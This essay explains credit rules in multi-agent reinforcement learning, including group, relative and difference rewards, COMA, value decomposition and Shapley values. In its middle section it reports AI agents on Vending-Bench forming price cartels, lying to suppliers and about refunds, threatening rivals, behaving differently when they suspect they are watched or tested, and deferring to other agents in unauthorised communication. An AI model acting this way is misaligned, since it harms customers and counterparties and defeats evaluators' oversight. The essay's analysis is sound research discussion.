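An agent trained on the group's reward is easy to exploit. Suppose a worker with w = 1 meets a partner that always attacks. If the worker holds back, it earns 0 and the attacker earns 4, for a group total of 4. If it hits back, they earn 1 each, for a total of 2. In single rounds, training therefore teaches the worker never to hit back. The same happens at any weight above 1/3, because the gain from attacking, 1 − 3w, is then negative however often the partner attacks. Language models trained on summed rewards have the same weakness.

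Over repeated rounds, even a group-minded worker could benefit from retaliating, if that made its partner stop attacking. But it can learn this only from partners that attack and then stop when it retaliates, and such partners become rare if everyone in training shares the group reward. Baker (2020) raises this objection to training purely prosocial agents in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, arguing that if they never encounter defection in training, developers have no guarantee of how they will behave when they meet it later.

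Baker instead varied the credit rule between episodes, dividing the agents into random groups at the start of each one and setting random amounts of reward sharing within each group. Every agent received a noisy report of who was sharing with whom and a measure of how noisy the report was. An agent that was unsure whether its partner shared its reward had to judge from the partner's behaviour. Baker then tested the agents with no reward sharing and no noise in the reports.

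In a repeated prisoner's dilemma lasting ten rounds on average, agents trained on their own rewards learned to always defect. Agents trained with random sharing cooperated with each other, but defected more against a fixed defector than against a fixed cooperator. In this game, reciprocity never appeared when agents shared their rewards equally within teams and knew exactly who their teammates were. Reciprocity appeared sooner with softer sharing and more uncertainty about who was on each team.

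The agents could also learn from games they had only watched. In groups of three, an agent meeting a fixed player for the first time defected more often if it had seen that player defect against someone else. This ability was far from reliable. Baker also notes that reciprocity can be dangerous, because two agents playing tit-for-tat can keep punishing each other indefinitely after a single mistake.

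### Agents outside the group

A group reward protects only the agents whose rewards it includes. Baker's game Oasis illustrates the risk to other agents. Three simulated agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive and receive a large penalty when they die. They lose health over time, regain it by eating, and can attack each other. There is enough food for only two, and a dead agent returns at the edge of the map after 100 steps.

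Agents trained on their own rewards died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with random, uncertain reward sharing died less and received more reward, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Two of them had learned to ally and mostly keep the third away from the food, even though no agents shared rewards during the test. Deaths can include starvation, so this is not a count of attacks. In a separate test, Baker trained two agents as a fixed team against the third, and their cooperation let them control the food and exclude the third agent even more consistently.

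Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, credited agents with each other's rewards according to genetic similarity instead of dividing them into insiders and outsiders. Each agent had six "genes", each with two variants, and weighted another agent's reward by the fraction of genes they shared. The 64 agents, one for each possible combination of genes, played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They could recognise each opponent and learned a separate response to it, but they could not see its genes.

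Without the shared reward, all the agents defected. With it, they cooperated with close relatives and defected against more distant agents. The boundary matched Hamilton's rule from biology, which predicts cooperation when relatedness is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. For the two-worker payoffs, this ratio is again 1/3, which corresponds to sharing two of six genes. By this rule, an agent would not attack the 41 others that shared three or more of its genes, would be indifferent towards the 15 that shared two, and would attack the seven that shared one or none.

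Such a rule can produce conflicts that do not follow team lines. An agent with the genes 000000 shares half of them with 111000 and half with 000111, so it would not attack either, but those two share no genes and would attack each other.

The agents treated distant relatives much as agents trained only on their own reward treat everyone. Giving another agent's reward a weight near zero makes that agent's loss almost irrelevant but not desirable, so they were defecting for their own gain and not out of spite. In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart and had to use one policy for all of them. They cooperated more when most of their encounters were within their own genetic community. A stranger who met such an agent would benefit from the cooperation the agent had learned among relatives.

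### Deference to other agents

Cooperative training may also make agents too willing to go along with each other. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), reports OpenAI's view that training agents as subagents, which carry out tasks for an orchestrating agent, played an important role in making them defer to other agents. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, and it attributed their unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training. This evidence concerns multi-agent training in general and does not isolate the effect of a group reward. Still, an agent that has learned not to attack for its own gain could attack because another agent asked it to.

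## Does crediting agents for beating others breed spite and threats?

Relative reward is an agent's own payoff minus its partner's, so the weight w on the partner's payoff is −1. An attack in the two-worker game then raises the attacker's training reward by 1 − 3w = 4, with 1 coming from the attacker's gain and 3 from the victim's loss.

In the altered game, an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 3, so it changes the attacker's training reward by −1 − 3w. That change is −1 under own reward and +2 under relative reward, and it is positive whenever w is below −1/3. Training with such a weight therefore teaches the worker to give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's, even in a single round with nobody to deter. The last-round test for spite would flag this worker, although its network may have learned only that attacks bring reward.

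Suppose the two workers in the altered game attack with probabilities p and q. The first earns 3 − p − 3q and the second earns 3 − q − 3p, so the first's relative reward is 2(p − q). Each worker can raise its relative reward by attacking more, so both end up always attacking. Each then earns −1, compared with 3 when neither attacks. Their relative rewards are 0 in both cases, so the training signal doesn't reflect the loss.

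### Rankings, tournaments and wins

Developers can create the same incentive without subtracting one agent's payoff from another's. If an agent gets +1 for finishing with the higher total and −1 for finishing with the lower, its reward depends only on the sign of the difference. Suppose a worker in the altered game trails by 1 before the last round and its partner holds back. A destructive attack lowers the worker's total by 1 and its partner's by 3, so the worker wins by 1.

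In tournament selection, a developer lets several agents play each other, copies the highest scorers and discards the rest. Even if each agent learns only from its own reward while it plays, selection still favours agents that lower their rivals' scores.

Comparing agents gives them an incentive to harm others when they can lower the scores against which the developer judges them. If two candidates play separate partners and the developer keeps the higher scorer, neither candidate can improve its chances by lowering its partner's score. The advantage doesn't create this incentive either, because it compares an agent's result with the agent's own average.

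Larger groups can weaken the motive to attack. Suppose each of n agents trains on its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. An attack that lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 then changes the attacker's training reward by −1 + 3/(n − 1), which is +2 with two agents, +0.5 with three, zero with four and negative with more. More damaging attacks can still raise the attacker's training reward in larger groups. In McKee and colleagues' groups of five, a beam hit lowered the shooter's payoff by 1 and the target's by 50, so under this rule it would raise the shooter's training reward by 11.5.

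### One number in Pong

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015), two deep Q-networks each control a paddle in the video game Pong. An agent always loses 1 point when it misses the ball. When it puts the ball past its opponent, it receives ρ points. The researchers varied ρ across nine values from +1 to −1.

This is the weight formula in another form. If an agent's own reward is −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, ρ equals −w. So ρ = 1 gives relative reward, ρ = 0 gives own reward, and ρ = −1 gives group reward.

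After training, Tampuu and colleagues ran ten test games at each setting. They measured how many times the paddles hit the ball per point, how often it bounced off the walls on its way across, and how long the agent that had last scored took to serve. If neither agent chose to serve, random actions would restart play after a little over 400 frames on average.

| ρ | Weight w | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
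|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

With relative reward, the agents served quickly and often sent the ball off the walls. With group reward, they sent it almost straight across and avoided serving, because they could only lose points in a new rally. Rallies averaged 655 hits, but their length varied widely. In some, both paddles settled at the top edge and kept the ball going for a very long time.

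Play did not change in proportion to ρ. Rally length barely changed between ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and very long rallies appeared only at −0.75 and −1. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that cooperation would have appeared at higher values of ρ if the networks had estimated their rewards more accurately. Two evenly matched players with opposed rewards should each expect a reward of about zero, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations.

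The experiment shows that a credit rule can determine whether agents try to make each other fail. It doesn't test for spite, because agents don't sacrifice any of their own payoff to score. Rally length is also a poor measure of hostility. The fully competitive agents had longer rallies than those at ρ = −0.5, because winning also requires learning to return the ball.

### Why pure competition leaves little room for threats

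A threat works only if the target does better by complying than by refusing. When two agents are trained purely on relative reward, one's gain is always the other's loss, so no deal can benefit both.

Suppose one worker in the altered game demands a payment of 1 in return for not attacking. If the target pays and is spared, it has 2 and the threatener has 4, so the target's relative reward is −2. If the target refuses and is attacked, it has 0 and the threatener has 2, so its relative reward is again −2. But attacking raises the threatener's relative reward by 2 whether or not the target has paid, so the threatener has no reason to spare it. If the target pays and is attacked anyway, its relative reward falls to −4. The target therefore has no reason to pay.

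A milder competitive motive is better suited to threats. At w = −1/4, the threatener loses 0.25 in training reward by attacking, instead of the 1 it would lose under own reward, and gains 1.25 by receiving the payment. It still prefers not to attack once the target has paid, but it loses little by punishing a refusal. Macé and colleagues make the same point about spite in general: a destructive conflict is less bad for an agent that values its opponent's losses.

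With three or more agents, threats can return even under pure relative reward, because two agents can both gain on a third. Each can then offer to help the other or threaten to withhold that help.

### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describe four ways in which training could produce a spiteful AI system. Relative reward is an example of the most direct one. If developers select the agent that scores highest against the others, harming the others helps an agent succeed, and it may come to value the harm itself.

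Spite could also be a commitment device. In Chicken, an agent gets its way if its opponent believes it would rather crash than back down. A spiteful disposition makes that belief more likely, so training could favour it even if every agent trains only on its own reward.

A model could also learn to retaliate by being trained to imitate people, who often retaliate even when it brings them no benefit. It may acquire their motive as well as their behaviour. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict.

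A useful disposition may generalise badly. For example, a system that learned to deter attacks could punish far more harshly than deterrence requires, as people sometimes do.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, draws a similar analogy with human evolution. Competition may have selected for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in people, and the report suggests that competitive training could do the same in AI systems. This might happen, for example, when developers select systems for their performance relative to others, or when the systems have opposed objectives, such as controlling a limited resource. Agents in Gathering had opposed objectives without any relative reward, but they showed no sign of spite.

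### Selecting on absolute performance

Where candidate models interact, Macé and colleagues propose selecting them on absolute instead of relative performance. In the altered game, this changes the reward for a destructive attack from +2 to −1, which removes the incentive to destroy. But absolute performance here is the agent's own reward, so agents still have an incentive to steal when it brings them a profit.

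Other suggested measures are replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, removing games like Chicken, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of demonstrations. These address ways agents could learn spite or threats that changing the reward alone would not prevent. Developers would also need to show that the measures did not make their systems much less competitive.

One objection is that rivals may offer worse deals to an agent they consider less spiteful. Suppose one agent proposes how to split 10, and a second agent either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the second agent cares only about its own payoff, it should accept any positive offer. If it gives the proposer's payoff a weight of −1/2, it accepts an offer of x only when x − (10 − x)/2 is at least zero, so it needs at least 3.33. At a weight of −1 it needs at least 5, so a proposer that knows the weight will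 offer more to the more spiteful agent.

But if the proposer doesn't know it and offers 1, both get nothing. Macé and colleagues expect other agents to react only weakly to a reduction in spite, because those agents may not know what determines an agent's preferences or may already have committed to a bargaining policy. The researchers also expect the intervention to matter most when developers have failed to align the AI system with human values, in which case a worse deal for that system is not the loss the objection describes. The argument about missing information seems weaker for a widely available model, since a rival could test it many times before bargaining with it.

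### Cartels among vending machines

One developer of recent language models removed training in dealing with adversarial agents, and Andon Labs, an outside company that evaluates AI agents, tested the next model. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business and scores it on its bank balance after a year. The model starts with $500 and must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and manage stock.

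In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Each keeps its own balance, but the balances also determine who wins. The test takes place after training, so these scores are a goal set in the model's instructions rather than a credit rule. Those instructions have included doing "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance.

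Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists three kinds of misconduct among Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview: forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

A cartel harms customers through higher prices, but not the rivals that join it. Joining one is also weak evidence that a model has learned to value beating others, because a cartel that raises every seller's profit by $100 puts none of them ahead. A model that only wants to increase its own balance has enough reason to join.

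### What Anthropic removed from training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 links some of the earlier misconduct to Opus 4.7's training on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has not published the credit rule it used in that training. The rule may have rewarded Opus 4.7 for its own profit, for outperforming other agents, for a grader's view of its conduct, or for something else. The case therefore links misconduct to a kind of training, but not to relative reward. The attribution also covers dishonesty, not cartels or threats, and Anthropic gives no comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the training.

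Opus 4.8 did much worse at the business than Opus 4.7. At maximum reasoning effort, its average final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At high effort, it averaged $5,787, compared with $7,971. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 also negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

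Anthropic attributes the gullibility and weaker negotiation to the missing training, but other problems also reduced the balance. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks. Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning at maximum effort filled its working memory, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost track of earlier events.

Macé and colleagues worried that other agents would offer less to an agent they believed was not spiteful. Opus 4.8's weaker bargaining resembles that problem but appears to have a different cause. The model seems to have lost some of its skill in spotting scams and getting good prices. Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore business ability without the misconduct.

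### Misconduct after the change

Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier kinds of concerning behaviour in its Vending-Bench 2 test of Opus 4.8, where the model plays alone. But in its own post, which also covers the Arena, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then joined the agreement and raised the prices of its core drinks by about 34%.

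Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they abandoned the agreed prices. In one message, it told a rival that Opus 4.8 and an ally had larger cash reserves, so the rival would run out of money first, then asked it to restore its prices. This is a threat in the strict sense because it makes a demand and the harm depends on refusal. A price war would also cut Opus 4.8's own profit, and the message doesn't show whether it would have started one.

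When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, its reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment. Andon Labs contrasts this with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave ethical reasons. A model that avoids collusion only because it might be caught may collude when it thinks it is unmonitored.

Its successor Claude Fable 5 colluded more. In five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large in either direction would arise about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

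Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon Labs found that it tried to coordinate more than twice as often even after adjusting for this. It planned to make one competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices, and it invented a cheaper quote when negotiating with a supplier. In one run it said price-fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later considered presenting a similar agreement as "market stabilization". It still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

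### Truces and price cuts

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as something that could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later proposed price floors and dividing up products between sellers.

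Opus 5 was not always the first to break an agreement. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Sol did not need to value its rivals' losses to undercut them. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers share 30 sales equally at the agreed price, each earns $6.50, while a seller that undercuts the others and takes all 30 sales earns $19.20. The price cut raises both the seller's own reward and its reward relative to its rivals, so we can't tell from the cut alone which motive produced it.

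Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched its price, which might have been retaliation or a way to win back customers. It told Sol that it would not report the undercutting to the simulated management, because undercutting was competitive, not fraudulent. But after Opus 5 matched its price, Сизов writes, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. The request had no effect because management never intervened in the game.

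Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered collusion about thirty times in four Arena games and rejected it every time. But it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Dishonesty and collusion therefore don't have to change together. Opus 5.5 also faced different opponents than Opus 5 did, and neither opponent colluded.

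High scores don't require lying either. In Andon Labs' solo tests, GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average balance, $15,515, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, came second with $14,428.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, complicates these comparisons because it recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and bargained weakly. Its caution may be better evidence of how it behaves when it suspects it is being observed than of what it learned from competing with other agents.

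## How do difference rewards and counterfactual baselines isolate one agent's contribution?

Group reward discourages attacks that hurt the group more than they help the attacker, but it gives every agent the same reward regardless of what each one did. When exactly one of the two workers attacks, the attacker and its victim both get a training reward of 4. A worker's training reward rises by 2 if it holds back and by another 2 if its partner does, so it can take many rounds for the effect of the worker's own choice to show.

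A third agent that stands idle beside two peaceful workers and affects nothing also gets a training reward of 6, so training may strengthen whatever it happened to be doing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call such rewards spurious. They also explain how lazy agents arise, using the example of a two-player football team trained on goals scored. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

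### Comparing the outcome with a default

The difference reward subtracts what the group would have earned if the agent had done something else. Write G for the group reward, a for the agent's action, o for everyone else's actions, and c for a fixed default action. The agent then trains on

D(a) = G(a, o) − G(c, o)

The idle agent always scores 0, because the total is the same whatever it does.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. The default can be any action or, as in the film, absence. The table shows one worker's training reward under each choice. It assumes a worker left alone earns 3, or 2 if it attacks, since attacking lowers its reward even when there is no target.

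| Training reward | Attacks, partner peaceful | Attacks, partner attacks | Holds back, partner peaceful | Holds back, partner attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Difference from holding back | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference from attacking | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference from absence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In every row, holding back scores 2 more than attacking, whatever the partner does. When the default is either of the two actions, the partner's choice no longer affects the score, so one round of each action is enough to show which is better. The partner's choice still has some effect when the default is absence.

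The absence version equals the agent's own payoff minus the harm its presence does to others. A worker that attacks a peaceful partner gains 4 and lowers the partner's payoff by 3, which leaves 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction sets prices by the same comparison, since each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders.

In Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 60 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. If x agents come on the same night, their total enjoyment is x·e^(−x/3), which is highest when three come. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6 for the week. Spreading the agents evenly gives about 3.4.

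An agent on the night with 42 visitors gets almost no enjoyment. If it trained on its own enjoyment, it would learn to move to a night with three visitors, where it would get 0.26. But its arrival would reduce that night's total enjoyment from 1.10 to 1.05, so moving has a difference reward of −0.05, while staying has one of almost zero. Training on the difference reward would therefore encourage the agent to stay, even though it would enjoy moving more.

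In these experiments, agents trained on the group reward did poorly. Difference rewards with absence as the default did much better, but a default of attending every night worked badly when agents could choose only a few nights. The best default was attending one-seventh of every night, which approximated an agent's average choice. No agent could do this, but the designer only needs to calculate G for it.

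### Averaging over the agent's own policy

Wolpert and Tumer derived that choice as an approximation to a more general rule. Instead of picking one default, the designer can average over everything the agent might have done, weighting each action b by the probability π(b) that the agent's policy gives it:

D(a) = G(a, o) − Σ π(b) G(b, o), summed over the agent's actions b

The aristocrat utility is the total reward minus the average total across the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each one, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose a worker's partner holds back, and the total is 4 if the worker attacks and 6 if it holds back. If the worker attacks half the time, the average total is 5, so attacking scores −1 and holding back scores +1. If it attacks nine times in ten, the average falls to 4.2, and the scores become −0.2 and +1.8.

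The scores change even though the game stays the same. This is a problem for an agent that stores an estimated value for each action, because its policy changes as it learns, and that changes the reward it is trying to estimate. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a self-consistency problem and usually avoid it by using a fixed default.

Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* did use the average, and it worked well. Each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the aim is for the devices' errors to cancel out. With 100 agents, those trained on the group reward had difficulty learning. Those trained on the aristocrat utility did best, ahead of a search that kept any random change that improved the result. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility's advantage over that search grew to as much as a factor of twenty.

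### Why the ranking of actions does not change

Subtracting something from an agent's reward could in principle change what it learns to do. It does not change the ranking of the agent's actions if the subtracted amount is independent of its own action. Call that amount B(o), and compare any two actions x and y while the others' actions stay fixed:

D(x) − D(y) = [G(x, o) − B(o)] − [G(y, o) − B(o)] = G(x, o) − G(y, o)

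B(o) cancels out, so whichever action is better for the group also gives the agent a higher reward. This is why the gap is 2 in every row of the table.

The proof also means that difference rewards have the same faults as the group reward. Training still favours an attack if the attacker gains more than the victim loses, and harm to anyone outside the group still doesn't affect the reward.

Difference rewards also don't help agents leave a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents receive a common reward of 8 if both choose action A, 0 if both choose B, and -12 if they choose differently. Once both play B, either agent would lower the reward by 12 if it switched alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* proves that a game with a common reward keeps the same pure-strategy equilibria when each agent trains on its difference reward instead.

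The proof holds the others' actions fixed, which is reasonable within a round but not across rounds. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat for two rounds, and the worker holds back in the second. If the worker also holds back in the first, the pair earns 12 in total. If it attacks in the first, the partner attacks in the second, and the pair earns 4 + 4 = 8. The worker's attack therefore lowers the group's total by 4. But with holding back as the default, the worker's difference rewards are −2 in the first round and 0 in the second, which add up to only −2. The second-round calculation takes the partner's attack as given, so it leaves out the 2 points the group lost because the worker provoked that attack.

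Wolpert and Tumer addressed this by defining an agent's effect set as everything its action influences at any later time, and replacing all of it with fixed values. Here that means replacing the partner's second move as well as the worker's first, so the comparison becomes 8 − 12 = −4, the full loss. In the bar experiments, though, they approximated the effect set by assuming that an agent's actions did not influence other agents' actions, which would leave out retaliation.

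### COMA's central critic

Difference rewards also require working out what would have happened under the default. In a simple simulator, a developer can rerun the step once for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) presents COMA, a method for StarCraft, a war game whose random events cannot be replayed exactly. COMA uses a learned critic to estimate what would have happened under other actions.

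Training works as follows.

1. The agents act, each using only what it can see, and the system records the state, the joint action and the group reward.
2. A central critic learns to predict Q(s, a, o), the group's expected return from state s when one agent takes action a and the others take actions o.
3. For each agent, the critic keeps the others' actions fixed and estimates a value for every action the agent could have taken.
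4. The average of these values, weighted by the agent's current policy, is its counterfactual baseline.
5. The agent's policy makes the chosen action more likely if its value is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

The advantage used in the last step is

A(s, a, o) = Q(s, a, o) − Σ π(b) Q(s, b, o), summed over the agent's actions b

This is the aristocrat utility with the expected return instead of the immediate reward. In a single round against a peaceful partner, the advantages for a worker that attacks half the time are again −1 for attacking and +1 for holding back.

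The third step keeps the calculation manageable. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 possible joint actions, too many for the critic to output a value for each one. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs only ten values at a time, one for each action the remaining agent could take.

An ordinary baseline averages over every agent's actions instead. If both workers attack half the time, the average total is 4. The total is also 4 when one worker attacks and the other holds back, so both would get an advantage of 0. COMA's baseline gives the attacker −1 and the worker that holds back +1.

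Because the critic predicts the whole return, COMA can also account for later retaliation. In the two-round example, the critic should predict 8 after an attack and 12 after holding back. For a worker that attacks half the time in the first round, the advantage is −2 for attacking and +2 for holding back, and the difference of 4 is the full reduction in return from attacking. This works only if the critic has learned that an attack provokes another one.

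### Why the baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient

COMA's baseline changes as the policy changes, which was the source of the self-consistency problem. Here it does no harm. A policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of log π(a), the direction in which the action becomes more likely. Averaged over the agent's actions, the baseline B contributes

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) B = B Σ ∇π(a) = B ∇(Σ π(a)) = B ∇1 = 0

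The first step uses the identity ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). B can come outside the sum because it does not depend on the agent's chosen action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds for any such B, so the baseline does not change the average update, even if it changes between training steps.

The baseline affects how much individual updates vary. Suppose a worker attacks with probability p = 0.5 and its partner holds back. The gradient of the log-probability of the worker's action with respect to p is 2 if the worker attacks and −2 if the worker holds back.

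| Signal | Update after an attack | Update after holding back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward | 2 × 4 = 8 | −2 × 6 = −12 | −2 |
| COMA advantage | 2 × (−1) = −2 | −2 × 1 = −2 | −2 |

Both signals reduce the worker's tendency to attack by the same amount on average. With group reward, each attack makes further attacks more likely, and the worker improves only because holding back lowers that likelihood by more than attacking raises it. With the baseline, every round makes further attacks less likely.

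COMA and group reward therefore favour the same behaviour when the critic is accurate. COMA's less noisy signal can help agents learn that behaviour faster, or learn it at all, but it does not make them give more weight to a victim's losses than the group reward already does.

### Differencing the reward instead of the return

An accurate critic is hard to train because it learns partly from its own predictions, and the returns it has to predict change as the agents' policies change. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the immediate reward instead. Its method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates the aristocrat utility at each step and sums the discounted results. If the reward function is unknown, a second version trains a network to predict it. This is easier than training a critic because the reward for a given state and joint action does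 not change during training.

The tests of both versions used a 10 × 10 grid. In one task, a team had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other it had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. When the reward function was known, the agents consistently learned good policies. The version with a learned reward network also beat COMA, although in the landmark task it fell short of the best results as teams grew. In the prey task with five or eight agents, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the group reward.

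The theory behind Dr.Reinforce is weaker than these results. Castellini and colleagues tried to prove that the amount they subtract is a baseline that doesn't change the expected gradient. But that amount includes terms from later steps, and the agent's current action can affect the states at those steps, so the amount can't be moved outside the sum as B was.

This leaves delayed effects out of the update. At each later step, the aristocrat utility averages to zero over the agent's own policy, because it measures how much better or worse an action is than that policy's average. With exact rewards, only the immediate difference remains in the expected update. In the tit-for-tat example, the worker would get −1 for attacking first and +1 for holding back, a gap of 2 instead of 4, and the retaliation that followed an attack would not affect what the worker learned. The method may still do well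 when immediate rewards are a good guide, as in the landmark task, where the reward at every step depends on the team's distance from the landmarks.

### Splitting the group's value between agents

Value decomposition doesn't explicitly calculate what would have happened otherwise. In Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition network (VDN), each agent has its own network that assigns a value to each of its actions. During training, the system adds these values together and adjusts all the networks so that the sum predicts the group's return:

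Q(group) ≈ Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + …

After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. Together, these choices also maximise the sum of the agents' values, so the agents need no central controller.

The two-worker game fits this form exactly. If each agent's network gives 3 to holding back and 1 to attacking, the sums are 6, 4, 4 and 2, which are the four group totals. Each worker learns that attacking is worth 2 less than holding back, the same gap as under a difference reward. *Decomposed Soft Actor Critic Method for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that this kind of linear decomposition implicitly implements difference rewards.

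A plain sum of the agents' individual values can't represent every game. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one agent first chooses which of two games the agents will play. In the first, they receive 7 whatever they do. In the second, they receive 8 if both pick action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN estimated the best outcome of the second game at about 6.5, so its agents chose the first game and received 7 instead of 8.

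QMIX replaces the sum with a network that can combine the agents' values in more complex ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the group's. Each agent can therefore still choose its own action, and in this example QMIX found the outcome worth 8. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even this factorisation may not be possible in every problem. It fails in the earlier game with outcomes of 8, 0 and −12, where A is the better choice if the partner plays A and the worse one if the partner plays B, so no single ranking of an agent's actions fits both cases. However, an agent that observed its partner's previous move can rank its actions differently depending on that move.

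### Averaging over every possible team

Difference rewards that use an agent's absence as the default also need not add up to what the group earned. When one worker attacks a peaceful partner, the attacker's contribution is 4 − 3 = 1 and the victim's is 4 − 2 = 2. These add up to 3, although the pair earned 4. The two would have earned 5 working separately, and the calculation subtracts the missing 1 from both contributions. When agents produce more together than apart, the sum can instead exceed what the group earned. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example with three agents whose difference rewards add up to 15 when the team earned 14.

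The Shapley value fixes this by considering every order in which the team could have assembled. In each order, an agent's contribution is the amount by which the total rises when it joins, and its share is the average of these contributions. In symbols, with n agents and v(C) for what a smaller team C would earn, the share is

φ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with the agent) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every team C without the agent, and the first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of C join before the agent.

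Two workers can arrive in two orders. If the attacker comes first, it adds 2, and if it comes second, it raises the total from 3 to 4 and adds 1. Its share is the average, 1.5. The victim adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5, and the two shares add up to 4. If the attacker had held back, it would have added 3 in either order, for a share of 3, so attacking lowers its credit by 1.5.

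Making the attack reduces the attacker's reward by 1, and the Shapley value assigns that whole loss to the attacker. The attack also reduces the victim's reward by 1, but the Shapley value splits this loss equally between attacker and victim. It is calculated only from what each team would earn, so it can't be used to identify who caused the loss.

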